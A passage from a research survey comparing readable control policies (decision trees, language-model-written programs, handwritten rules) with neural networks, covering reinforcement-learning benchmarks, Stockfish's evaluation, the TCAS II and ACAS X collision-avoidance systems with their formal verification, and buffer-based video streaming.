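SYMPOL came close to the network on three tasks and failed badly on Lunar Lander. Part of its loss on Pendulum is probably due to the search missing a better policy that was available. VIPER's 16-leaf tree scored −207 there using only full torque in one direction or the other, which a policy with adjustable torque could also do.

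The Lunar Lander result is harder to interpret. Paleja and colleagues' eight-leaf tree landed as well as a network, but each of its leaves held a formula. SYMPOL's tree may need many more leaves to steer as smoothly, because each leaf holds a single fixed choice.

Marton and colleagues also tested five simple grid worlds, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava". The SYMPOL tree matched or came close to the network on four of them. On the fifth, which involved crossing a strip of lava, the tree scored 0.95 and the network 0.76.

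Other methods search for programs without a network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies one to factory scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs on shared machines as early as possible. Its programs use five quantities, such as the share of free machines, to choose one of five rules that factories already use, such as doing the shortest operation first. The algorithm randomly changes the program's structure, tunes the weights in its conditions and keeps the best version.

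Hu and colleagues report that the programs beat both the existing rules and neural schedulers on public benchmarks, even after only 100 training episodes. On large problems, they came close to or beat a specialised solver run for an hour. Much of this success probably comes from a good choice of building blocks, since each program starts from rules that engineers have already refined.

### Compact trees trained on recorded robot data

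Polenciuc's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (2025), reports the largest losses for readable trees. Polenciuc trained the trees on recordings of three simulated walking robots, with no interaction with the simulation. Each tree received the robot's state, the time and a target for the return still to be earned, and predicted the recorded action. Polenciuc compared the trees with an ensemble of 1,000 trees trained on the same recordings. On the scale below, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

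| Policy | Size limit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 3 levels or 8 leaves | 8.0 |
| Medium tree | 5 levels or 32 leaves | 10.7 |
| Large tree | 20 levels and 1,024 leaves | 29.3 |
| Very large tree | 30 levels, any number of leaves | 63.6 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 trees | 76.8 |

The small trees kept about 10% of the ensemble's score and the medium ones 14%. Using a separate tree for each motor raised the average for large trees to 38.1, but a robot with six motors then needs six trees.

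Learning only from recordings made the task harder, because no tree could practise recovering from its own mistakes. This can't explain the whole loss, since the ensemble learned the same way. The target return is another likely cause, because each tree had to use its few leaves to represent a range of policies, from poor behaviour for low targets to good behaviour for high ones. These results don't show that the robots need a large policy, since Mania and colleagues' linear policies controlled the same three robots with at most 102 weights.

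The trees' scores also varied erratically with the target. One very large tree scored 114 with a target of 0.90 and 59 with a target of 0.85. Polenciuc reports each policy's score at its best target, which makes all of these results look better than they would be in normal use. To predict what such a tree will do next, a reader would also need to know the rewards earned so far.

### Why training can miss a tree that exists

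DTPO and SYMPOL limit the tree's size or depth in advance. In 2021, Nicholay Topin and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, in which reinforcement learning determines the tree's size. At each turn, the policy either takes a real action or tests the state, for example by checking whether x is at most 1. It chooses using only the results of its tests since the last real action. A policy that always responds to the same results in the same way is a decision tree, with tests as its branching points and real actions as its leaves.

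The state must be hidden from the policy, because a policy with access to it would gain nothing from performing tests. Kohler and colleagues (2026) show that hiding the state makes the problem equivalent to learning a memoryless policy under partial observation, which researchers have studied since the 1990s. Under partial observation, different states can produce the same observation, and a memoryless policy chooses each action using only the current observation. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, even with an exact model of the environment.

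The example is a square of four cells with the goal at the bottom right. An episode starts in a random cell, and every action taken at the goal earns a reward of 1. The best tree tests only whether the walker is in the left column. If it is, it moves right, and otherwise it moves down. From the top left, it goes right, then down, and then stays at the goal.

During training, each test takes a turn and earns the policy a small reward that the designer chooses. A higher reward encourages more tests. The table gives the value of several policies for a test reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, calculated with Kohler and colleagues' formulas.

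| Policy during training | Value |
|---|---|
| Choose right or down at random | about 98 |
| One test, then right or down | 74 |
| Perform tests forever | 50 |
| Always move right | 50 |

The one-test tree is the best deterministic policy. But in almost all of 100 runs at this setting, Q-learning settled on a tree with no tests, which repeats one action forever and so never reaches the goal from half of the cells.

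Several things mislead the algorithm. Acting at random scores higher than the best tree because it spends no turns on tests, but a random policy isn't a fixed tree. From the top right cell, always moving down has a value of 99, compared with 74 for the tree, although it fails from the left column. Before any test, the policy can't distinguish between these cells, so the algorithm has to average over them. That average depends on which cells the current policy tends to visit, so changing one decision alters the apparent value of the others.

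The search is also larger. An ordinary policy for this grid chooses one of four moves in each of four cells, so there are 256 possible policies. With two tests, there are nine possible sets of results and six choices after each, which gives about 10 million policies.

This failure is a search gap, because the one-test tree is as good as any unrestricted policy in the original grid. Q-learning's success rate was 3% for the tree and 50% for an unrestricted policy. Both rates include many poor training settings, so poor settings alone can't explain the difference. Giving the algorithm the true state during training, though not afterwards, reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

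Kohler and colleagues then made the next state random whatever the policy did, which turned the task into a prediction task. The same algorithms now found the best tree consistently. The difficulty therefore came from the combination of hidden states and actions that affect what comes next, not from the tree form alone.

They also tried the method on CartPole, where the maximum score was 200, using trees of at most two levels. The best settings averaged 53 with one learning algorithm and 139 with another, although a few runs found trees that scored 160 to 175. A typical tree that imitated a network scored 185, and the best scored 200.

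Imitation can also fail. At the goal of the small grid, all four moves are equally good. If the expert moves left there, it uses three moves in total, and a tree with one test can't copy it because it can choose only two. When the expert broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree. Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers work on imitation or on trees with a fixed structure, where training does not have to discover the tests one by one.

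### Whether programs generalise better

Readable policies might make up for a lower return in training by performing better in new situations. In Verma and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the racing programs completed all four tracks they had not trained on, while the faster networks crashed on every one. Three later papers also reported that programs generalised better than networks.

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined all four papers and suspected that the networks had crashed because they drove too fast. The original reward was the car's speed along the track, minus penalties for moving sideways and for being away from the centre. The researchers halved the weight on speed and trained new networks. In the table, the policies tested on the two tracks below G-Track-1 were trained on G-Track-1, and those tested on the last two tracks were trained on Aalborg.

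| Track | Program's lap | Original network's lap | Cautious network's lap | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

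Most cautious networks that learned their training track could also drive on new tracks, and on Ruudskogen they were 33 seconds faster than the program. But more than half of the networks never learned to complete a lap of their training track. Speed alone can't explain which policies generalise, because the program drove G-Track-1 faster than the cautious networks and still completed both new tracks.

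In Karel, a grid world in which a robot climbs stairs, escapes mazes and moves markers, the difference came mostly from the inputs. The programs received only the cells around the robot as input, while one of the original networks received the whole grid. That network was trained on grids up to 12 cells wide and failed on grids 100 cells wide. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same inputs as the programs, plus the robot's last action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the large grids in four of five tasks. The programs scored 1.00 in two of those four tasks, and 0.21 and 0.45 in the other two.

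A narrow view helps because the robot can follow a wall in the same way in a maze of any size. A network that sees the whole grid can learn patterns that hold only on small grids. A programming language often restricts the view automatically, but a designer can restrict a network's view too.

In the third task, driving out of a tight parking space, neither form generalised reliably. Programs succeeded in 26% of attempts in training and 16% in the tighter test spaces. Networks succeeded in 86% of attempts in training and 18% in the test spaces. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, and none of the 15 networks did.

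Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage on tasks that need an exact procedure with organised memory. They built mazes with so few walls that following a wall no longer works. A network with memory scored 0.09 on the training mazes. A program written with a language model's help solved mazes of every size tested, using breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of places to explore. The comparison is not quite fair, because the program could jump between distant cells while it searched.

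A readable policy doesn't necessarily generalise either. Marton and colleagues trained a SYMPOL tree to reach a goal in a grid with lava, where the goal was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but they could see from its rules that it only followed the wall and avoided lava, without checking for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the tree got stuck, and so did the neural policies. After they retrained it on random layouts, the tree looked for the goal and reached it.

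## Control programs written by language models

Readable policies often performed worse than networks at controlling walking robots and playing video games, but most methods for producing them either copied a network or tried small changes and kept the ones that helped. A language model can instead take the record of a failed run as input, suggest what went wrong and rewrite the program to fix it. If this produces much better programs of the same form, at least part of the earlier loss was a search gap. Each program's score also puts an upper limit on the representation gap, because the best program of that form must score at least as well.

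### Write, run, read and revise

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, used a simple version of the loop on six Atari games:

1. The model receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and velocities, and a list of allowed actions. It writes a Python function that turns the first list into an action.
2. The program plays one episode without any help from the model.
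3. The model receives a record of the episode and the score, and writes a revised program.
4. The last two steps repeat until the programs have played 20 episodes. The best-scoring program is the result.

In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and held still within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, on a scale from −21 to 21, because the paddle kept arriving late. The revised program aimed for the ball's predicted height five steps later and held still only within 4 pixels of that. It scored 18 in its first episode. Suppose the ball is at height 100, measured down from the top of the screen, and falling by 3 pixels a step, while the paddle is at 106. The old program would hold still because the paddle is only 6 pixels from the ball's height. The new one would predict that the ball will be at 115 and move the paddle down.

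Such jumps were unusual. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best earlier program in the same run, so the method depends on saving the best program.

Telling the model why a program failed makes the search much faster. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) splits each revision between two model calls. In the first, the model diagnoses the failure from images of the run, and in the second, it uses the diagnosis to rewrite the code. This method solved Acrobot, Pendulum and Lunar Lander after medians of 13, 20 and 24 calls, compared with 28, 46 and 43 for a version that received only numerical results.

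Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write a 59-line program for Lunar Lander. The program scored 143.6 on average, compared with 214 for a PPO network trained for a million steps, but it landed successfully more often, 70% of the time compared with 60%. That is a difference of one landing if the success rates come from 10 episodes each, the number Guo and colleagues used to score programs during the search. The network was also a weak benchmark, since Hu and colleagues' network scored 283 on a similar version of the task.

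### Atari games, changed physics and robots

Ahmed and colleagues' programs outscored a PPO network trained for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but scored lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. On most games, the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps of practice. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote the programs, so a stronger model might have done better. However, the reported scores are from the best single episode of each run, so a program that did well once by luck can score as high as one that does well consistently.

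All three programs written for Flappy Bird lasted the full 20,000 steps when the game was changed to have stronger gravity, added drag, a sudden increase in gravity partway through, or narrower gaps between pipes. Programs failed in five other cases. A search that adjusted their constants but not their structure fully restored performance in three of these. It could not fix the failure under reversed gravity, where flapping pushes the bird the wrong way and the program needs different logic.

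For ten simulated robot tasks, the language model writes only the ingredients of the policy. These are 14 terms, such as the body's tilt, its forward speed and a wave that rises and falls with time. The random search that Mania, Guy and Recht used for linear policies then fits a table of weights W:

motor commands = W × (the 14 terms), cut off at the motors' limits

The HalfCheetah program moved its robot 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The Hopper and Walker2d programs scored 1,155 and 1,389 but moved theirs only 1.5 and 3.1 metres, because those tasks reward every step without a fall. Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs with methods that plan using a model of the robot, and with a network trained only on recordings. They did not test a network trained by trial and error, or the same random search applied to the raw inputs, so the results don't show how much the language model's terms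 helped.

Other studies used coding agents, language models that can run commands and edit files on their own. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 128 practice episodes on each of 16 tasks. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) had OpenAI's Codex agent write and maintain control programs for robots and games. The table compares HalfCheetah results from both studies with those of Ringer and Tokic, although the versions of the task may differ.

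| HalfCheetah policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Network (Ringer and Tokic) | 8,898 |
| Tree copied from the network, up to 1,024 leaves (Ringer and Tokic) | 5,023 |
| Best program after 128 practice episodes (Wang and colleagues) | 606 |
| Program with 14 terms and fitted weights (Ahmed and colleagues) | 3,959 |
| Program that plans ahead with a physics model (Weng) | 11,837 |

The only program to beat the network uses a physics model to compare possible movements before it acts. Without planning, the programs scored less than half as much as the network. These results support Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that requiring a readable model of the world may sacrifice less capability than requiring a readable policy. However, someone checking the program has to trust the physics model as well as the code, and the model would not exactly match a real robot's physics.

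### Policies written from source code

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues let Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, read each simulator's source code, which defines its physics and rewards. Codex could test its programs for up to 1,600 episodes per task but could not train a neural network. The finished programs received only the inputs a network would receive. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the experiment without giving Codex the source code.

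| Task | Program, no source code | Program, with source code | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, average of four (% won) | 91.5 | 96.2 | 42.7 |
| Grid worlds, average of four (% solved) | 100 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 291 | 290 | 228 |
| Lunar Lander with wind | 281 | 278 | 148 |
| BipedalWalker | 236 | 296 | 209 |
| BipedalWalker with obstacles | −28 | −13 | −96 |

With or without the source code, the programs beat these networks on 15 of 16 tasks. The exception was a StarCraft battle of eight marines against nine, where the network won 95% of games and the programs won 79% to 85%. DreamerV3, a network that learns its own model of the world, also beat the programs on both walking tasks.

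The agent also wrote policies from recordings alone, without running them. The table compares these policies with the method that had the best average among six that train networks on recordings.

| Tasks learned from recordings | Program | Best network method |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a ball through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through mazes | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
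| Following written instructions in a grid world (% solved) | 99.3 | 65.3 |
| Walking and running robots | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

Source code helped most when the agent couldn't experiment. On kitchen recordings with few complete examples, it raised the score from 41 to 96.

Some programs depended heavily on the exact task. Zhang and colleagues asked the agent to adapt its program for battles of 8 against 9 to other army sizes without testing the result. The new programs won 94% of battles of 10 against 11, but only 14% of battles of 5 against 6 and none of 27 against 30.

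### When only the searcher changes

Python programs can use memory, loops and formulas that a small tree can't, so these successes don't prove that earlier trees failed because of poor search. Comparing different language models on the same tasks gives clearer evidence about search, since the permitted form stays the same.

*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that wrote programs for simulated tasks such as packing objects and clearing obstacles. Each agent could experiment with the simulator but couldn't see its source code, and had $20 of model usage per attempt. On the 16 tasks that also had a planner designed by engineers, the planners succeeded 47% of the time. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 82% for Claude Opus 5 and 95% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had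 tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have overestimated the loss in success rate from using a program by at least 39 percentage points.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 wrote a BipedalWalker program that scored 249. The programs by Claude Opus 4.7, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored −16, −81 and −97, and random actions scored −101. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so luck may explain part of the difference.

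Even the best agent in Merler and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra, mostly failed when a robot had to sweep or pour many small objects. Its programs succeeded 3% of the time on a simple sweeping task and 14% on a scooping and pouring task. When the agent had the source code, those rates rose to 44% and 42%. A search gap therefore explains at least that increase, but the cause of the remaining failures is unknown.

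### Familiar tasks and weak benchmarks

Language models have probably seen solutions to many of these tasks in their training data. In Zhang and colleagues' BipedalWalker example, the agent improved a program by lowering a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22. The task's public source code includes a hand-written walking controller with the same 0.29 threshold, so the agent probably started from that controller. The source code for Lunar Lander also includes an example controller. An agent working on a new machine would have no such controller to start from.

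Merler and colleagues argue that memory can't explain all of their results, because the agents found strategies that the researchers had not seen in earlier work on the same tasks. Their tests also used more objects than the original benchmark. But their simulators, like Ahmed and colleagues' Atari setup, supply the exact position and shape of every object, so the programs never had to recognise objects themselves.

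Some of the networks were also weak baselines. The StarCraft networks trained for about 2 million steps and won no games on one map. On Lunar Lander, Zhang and colleagues' program scored 61 points more than their PPO network. But it scored about 9 points less than Paleja and colleagues' network, which scored 298.5, though this comparison is fair only if the test conditions were similar.

### How long the programs are

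None of these studies limited programs to a length that a person could check. The published examples range from a few lines to policies too long for anyone to read in full. The line counts below exclude comments and blank lines, except for the Lunar Lander program, where the count is the one Guo and colleagues report.

| Program | Approximate lines | What else a reader must check |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | Nothing |
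| StarCraft, 6 units against 24 | 20 | A fixed list of opening moves |
| HalfCheetah | 50 | 84 fitted weights |
| Lunar Lander | 59 | Nothing |
| Flappy Bird | 60 | Nothing |
| StarCraft, 8 units against 9 | 180 | 15 remembered quantities |
| Hopper, from recordings | not given | 24,000 to 48,000 stored examples |

A person can read the Pong program in a minute or two and work out any of its moves. The short StarCraft program is just as easy to follow, but its strategy is harder to understand. On the first turn it sends two units west, one south and three east, and the code contains no explanation of why this opening works.

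The 180-line program contains some clear rules. For example, a long-range unit retreats if an enemy swordsman comes within a distance of 2.8, or within 5.7 if the unit has just fired. But the program also has branches for three other battles, which never run in this one, and it stores 15 quantities that can affect later decisions. A programmer could probably understand it in a few hours, though predicting how eight copies will behave together is much harder.

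The terms in the HalfCheetah program have names, but its 84 weights are as hard to interpret as those of the linear walking policies. The Hopper policies look up similar situations among thousands of stored examples, so they are programs only in a technical sense. They scored 46 and 13 on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Because the Hopper policies weren't readable, we can learn little from their low scores about how much capability is lost by making policies readable.

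Even short programs can mislead a reader. Three conditions in the Flappy Bird program have no effect, because the bird does the same thing whether or not they hold. According to a comment in the Pong program, the paddle holds the centre position when there is no ball, but the code leaves the paddle wherever it is.

Programs can get shorter as they improve. As Guo and colleagues extended their search, the Lunar Lander program shrank from 80 lines to 59 while its score rose. Weng told the agent to simplify the code after each new best score, and to keep the simpler version only if it scored as well. Weng also argues that line count is a poor measure of how hard a program is to maintain, since 500 lines in separate, well-tested parts may be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect one another.

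### Pixels and tasks without a score

Language models have closed much of the search gap on tasks that supply a few meaningful inputs and a simulator that takes little compute to run. Their programs solved all four grid worlds and came within about 9 points of the best network on Lunar Lander. The gap is still large or unknown for running robots that can't plan ahead and for tasks with many loose objects.

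Weng provides the best evidence on raw images. Codex wrote programs for all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, using either the screen's pixels or the console's memory, and was not allowed to read the games' source code. On a scale where 1 matches a human player, the programs' median score was 0.83 using the better input for each game, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for two versions of PPO. With pixels alone, the programs reached 0.81 after about 10 million steps, while the two PPO versions reached 0.88 and 0.92.

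The programs scored far below PPO on some games, including Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner, which the medians don't show. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of correct moves, the best program scored 400 by replaying 86 fixed moves with almost no reference to the screen. Such a program is easy to read but would probably fail if anything in the game changed.

Atari is also an easy test of vision. The Breakout program finds the ball, paddle and bricks by their colours, which works because they always look the same. This method wouldn't work for pedestrians, who can appear in any clothing and any light. Weng can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, with Python code and no neural network, and suggests using small networks to recognise objects and programs to decide what to do. A person could then check the programs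 by reading them, but not the networks, as with the scorecard for medical scans.

Every program in these studies was also written to optimize a numerical score, and most agents could run their programs many times before submitting one. Tasks such as helping a customer or managing a project have no agreed score and no accurate simulator. Checking whether a revision improved a program for these tasks would require another method, and these studies did not test one.

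## Evidence from chess engines, aircraft collision avoidance and video streaming

Most of the policies compared so far were built by researchers for test tasks, so a weak policy on either side of a comparison could distort the result. In chess engines, aircraft collision avoidance and video streaming, engineers spent years refining readable rules that people relied on. Neural networks or large computed tables then competed with those rules for the same job.

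### Two ways to score a chess position

Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, chooses its moves using two separate parts: a search that tries out moves and replies, and an evaluation that scores each position where the search stops. Suppose the engine is comparing three moves. After move A, the opponent's two possible replies lead to scores of +0.3 and −1.2. The opponent will choose the second, so A is worth −1.2. After move B, the replies lead to +0.1 and +0.4, so B is worth +0.1. After move C, the first reply leads to −0.5, which already makes C worse than B, so the engine skips C's other replies.

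Until August 2020, the evaluation was a formula that experts wrote by hand from chess concepts and tuned over many test games. The developers then added a small neural network that could replace it. The network's inputs are little more than the positions of the pieces. The developers trained it on millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching ahead, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without running one.

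In the 60,000 fast games reported with the change, the version of Stockfish with the network won 40%, lost 14% and drew the rest, an advantage of about 93 Elo points. In a second test, with more time and computing power, the advantage was 89 points. According to Stockfish's documentation, reproduced on the chess site Lichess, the gap later grew to about 250 points, even though the engine typically examines only about half as many positions per second with the network.

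A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a win.

| Stronger version | Weaker version | Elo difference | Stronger version's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, August 2020 | Handwritten evaluation | 93 | 0.63 |
| Later network | Handwritten evaluation | 250 | 0.81 |
| Network plus some handwritten evaluation, 2023 | Network only | 2 | 0.503 |

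A player could score 0.81 by winning 62 games out of 100 and drawing the other 38.

The last row describes a hybrid. For several years Stockfish still used the handwritten formula in positions where one side had a decisive material advantage, because speed mattered more than precision there. In three test matches of 100,000 games each, the engine lost between 1.7 and 2.4 points without the formula. The developers deleted it anyway in August 2023, because it made up about a quarter of the code and they no longer thought it worth maintaining, as Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains. Stockfish 16.1 instead uses a second network to score easily decided positions quickly.

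The handwritten formula added only two points to an engine that already had a network. The loss from restricting the engine to the formula is much closer to 250 points. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the developers stopped improving the formula after 2020 but kept improving the network. They thought the formula was probably the best of its kind, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain most of the original 93-point gap.

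Even the handwritten version was only partly checkable. A person could find out why it preferred one position to another, but could not follow its search through millions of positions. The 250 points are therefore the loss from making just one component readable. Making the whole engine readable would weaken it far more.

### Rules and tables for avoiding collisions

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Congress called for such a system after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. The rule-based version now in use is TCAS II. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe its main steps:

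1. Assume that both aircraft will continue in a straight line, and estimate when they will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both numbers are small, prepare an instruction, called an advisory.
3. Work out what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended, and choose the direction that gives more separation.
4. Choose the gentlest rate of climb or descent that gives enough separation.

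For example, two aircraft that are 6 nautical miles apart and approaching each other at 900 knots will meet in 24 seconds.

These steps are easy to follow, but the full rules include many adjustments for sensor errors, differences between pilots and encounters with several aircraft. Engineers could read every rule in TCAS, but Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, report that it contained rules "whose justification has been lost". Attempts to correct one part had caused unexpected effects in others.

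TCAS II also relies on pilots responding in a standard way. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, it issued one aircraft an instruction to climb and another an instruction to descend. The pilot of the first aircraft instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Both aircraft were then descending, but TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second pilot, and they collided. Engineers later changed the rules to cover this situation.

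The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing ACAS X, a replacement for the collision avoidance system TCAS, since 2008. The version for large aircraft is ACAS Xa. Engineers write a Markov decision process that describes how aircraft move and how pilots respond, instead of writing rules. The model assigns a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to advisories. A computer then works backwards from the moment of possible collision and fills in a table with the expected penalty for each advisory in each state.

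Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. One step before the aircraft pass, the chance of a near-collision is 1% if the system issues no advisory and 0.1% if it advises the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 10 without the advisory and 2 with it, so the best action is to advise a climb. The computer then uses the 2 to calculate the best action one step earlier. If the risk without an advisory were only 0.05%, the expected penalty would be 0.5, and issuing no advisory would be better.

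For an early version, this calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a 300-megabyte table. Nobody can read such a table in full, but engineers can plot parts of it. One plot surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It showed that when two aircraft were at almost the same height, the best policy, unlike TCAS, sometimes delayed its advisory until it was clearer which aircraft would end up higher.

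Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand the optimised policy directly, and argued that safety experts would instead need confidence in the method that produced it. Experts can examine the model of aircraft and pilots, and Dalrymple and colleagues make the same argument for a readable world model.

### What the readable rules lose in the air

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compared the two systems in its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022). It simulated close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, using a model built from more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. ACAS Xa improved safety by 16% to 24% when pilots followed its advisories, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot did not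 comply, as at Überlingen, the improvement was about 47%. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

TCAS II did better in some cases:

- It was slightly safer between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system and both pilots complied. This difference was about a tenth the size of ACAS Xa's overall advantage.
- It issued advisories in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The encounters without advisories were ones where the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and the simulations found no harm to safety.
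- It failed to give a preliminary warning at least five seconds before an advisory in 71 encounters with unequipped aircraft, compared with 104 for ACAS Xa.
- It caused fewer changes of height of more than 300 feet.

The readable rules are less safe overall and interrupt pilots more often, so they fail the break-even rule for safety restrictions no matter how harmful a collision would be. But TCAS II may not be the best possible readable policy. Its designers chose to use a standard model of pilots, and a short rule could respond to a pilot who flies the wrong way. Some of the 47% difference may therefore be a search gap.

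A computed table can also be wrong where its model is incomplete. In the tests that Kochenderfer and colleagues reported in 2012, an early version of ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS for aircraft approaching parallel runways, an increase of more than a third. Its designers had not modelled these approaches, in which aircraft routinely fly close together without much danger.

### Checking a table that nobody can read

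Verifying the ACAS X table directly is impractical. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the number of cases at half a trillion or more. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found an indirect method with three steps:

1. For each advisory, work out a "safe region", a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory should prevent a near-collision.
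2. Prove with a computer that it does.
3. Check whether the table issues each advisory only inside its safe region.

A near-collision here means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. If the pilot responds at once, the slowest permitted response is to accelerate upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity for about three seconds and then climb at exactly 1,500 feet per minute. After t seconds, the aircraft has climbed at least

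25t − 25² ÷ (2 × 8.04) feet

because 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second and a quarter of gravity is 8.04 feet per second squared. After 20 seconds, it is at least 461 feet higher. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, it is at least 336 feet higher. An intruder is in the safe region if it always stays more than 100 feet below this lowest path, or more than 500 feet to the side.

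The theorem covers every flight in which each new advisory passes this test. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes it in a compact form, which in words is:

(valid starting conditions and a safe position) → [repeat: (a new advisory that passes the test, or no change), then the pilot's acceleration, then motion] no collision

The square brackets mean the conclusion holds after every possible run of the steps inside them. The pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates part of it.

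Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, then checked a development version of the table at all 648 billion combinations of values it stores. The check took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They repeated it under different assumptions about how quickly and how sharply pilots respond, which is why the table of results gives ranges.

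| Result | Combinations | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The advisory is outside its safe region, but another advisory would be inside | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 2.3% to 2.4% |
| The same, but allowing for one later correction | 32 to 899 million | 0.005% to 0.14% |
| No advisory passes, even with a later correction | 11.0 to 14.2 billion | 1.7% to 2.2% |

The second row is more informative because ACAS X can change its advice every second. Even in that row, some failures are not dangerous, because the safe regions leave out some positions that are safe. The last row includes cases where the aircraft are already too close for any manoeuvre to work. The team reported the failures to the ACAS X developers, who could then look for fixes.

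The check therefore proved much of the table safe and found specific entries to investigate, although nobody could read the whole table. People did have to read the formulas for the safe regions, which fit in a few lines of algebra. Jeannin and colleagues wrote these formulas by hand, partly because algorithm-generated versions are often too large to interpret.

The guarantee assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line. It also covers only the values stored in the table, whereas the real system estimates values between them and sometimes adjusts the result, for example near the ground. Cleaveland and colleagues later allowed the intruder to manoeuvre and proved that under certain conditions the pilot always has a way to avoid a collision, but they did not show that ACAS X always finds it.

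FlightGlobal reports that European Union law now requires aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers, or with a maximum take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes, to have either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS II. Regulators have therefore accepted ACAS Xa, a policy that nobody can read, while still allowing TCAS II's older rules.

### A simple rule for streaming video

A streaming service divides each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each chunk at several levels of quality. An algorithm chooses which version of each chunk to send. Larger versions look better but take longer to arrive, and the video stalls if the viewer's buffer, the store of video waiting to play, runs out.

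Buffer-based control chooses the size of each video chunk using only the amount of video in the buffer. With a 15-second buffer, for example, a rule might allow only the smallest version of a chunk when the buffer holds less than 3 seconds of video, and any version when it holds more than 12. Between those points, the size limit would rise linearly with the amount of video in the buffer. The rule doesn't need to forecast the connection's speed, because if the connection slows down for any reason, the buffer shrinks and the rule chooses smaller chunks.

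Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, tested this rule on Puffer, a Stanford University website that streams live television. Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users. The site assigned each viewing session to an algorithm at random, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main trial compared five algorithms over 13.1 years of video.

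| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels) | Change in quality between chunks (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer rule | Amount of video in the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| MPC | Planner with a simple speed forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| Robust MPC | The same planner, made more cautious | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |
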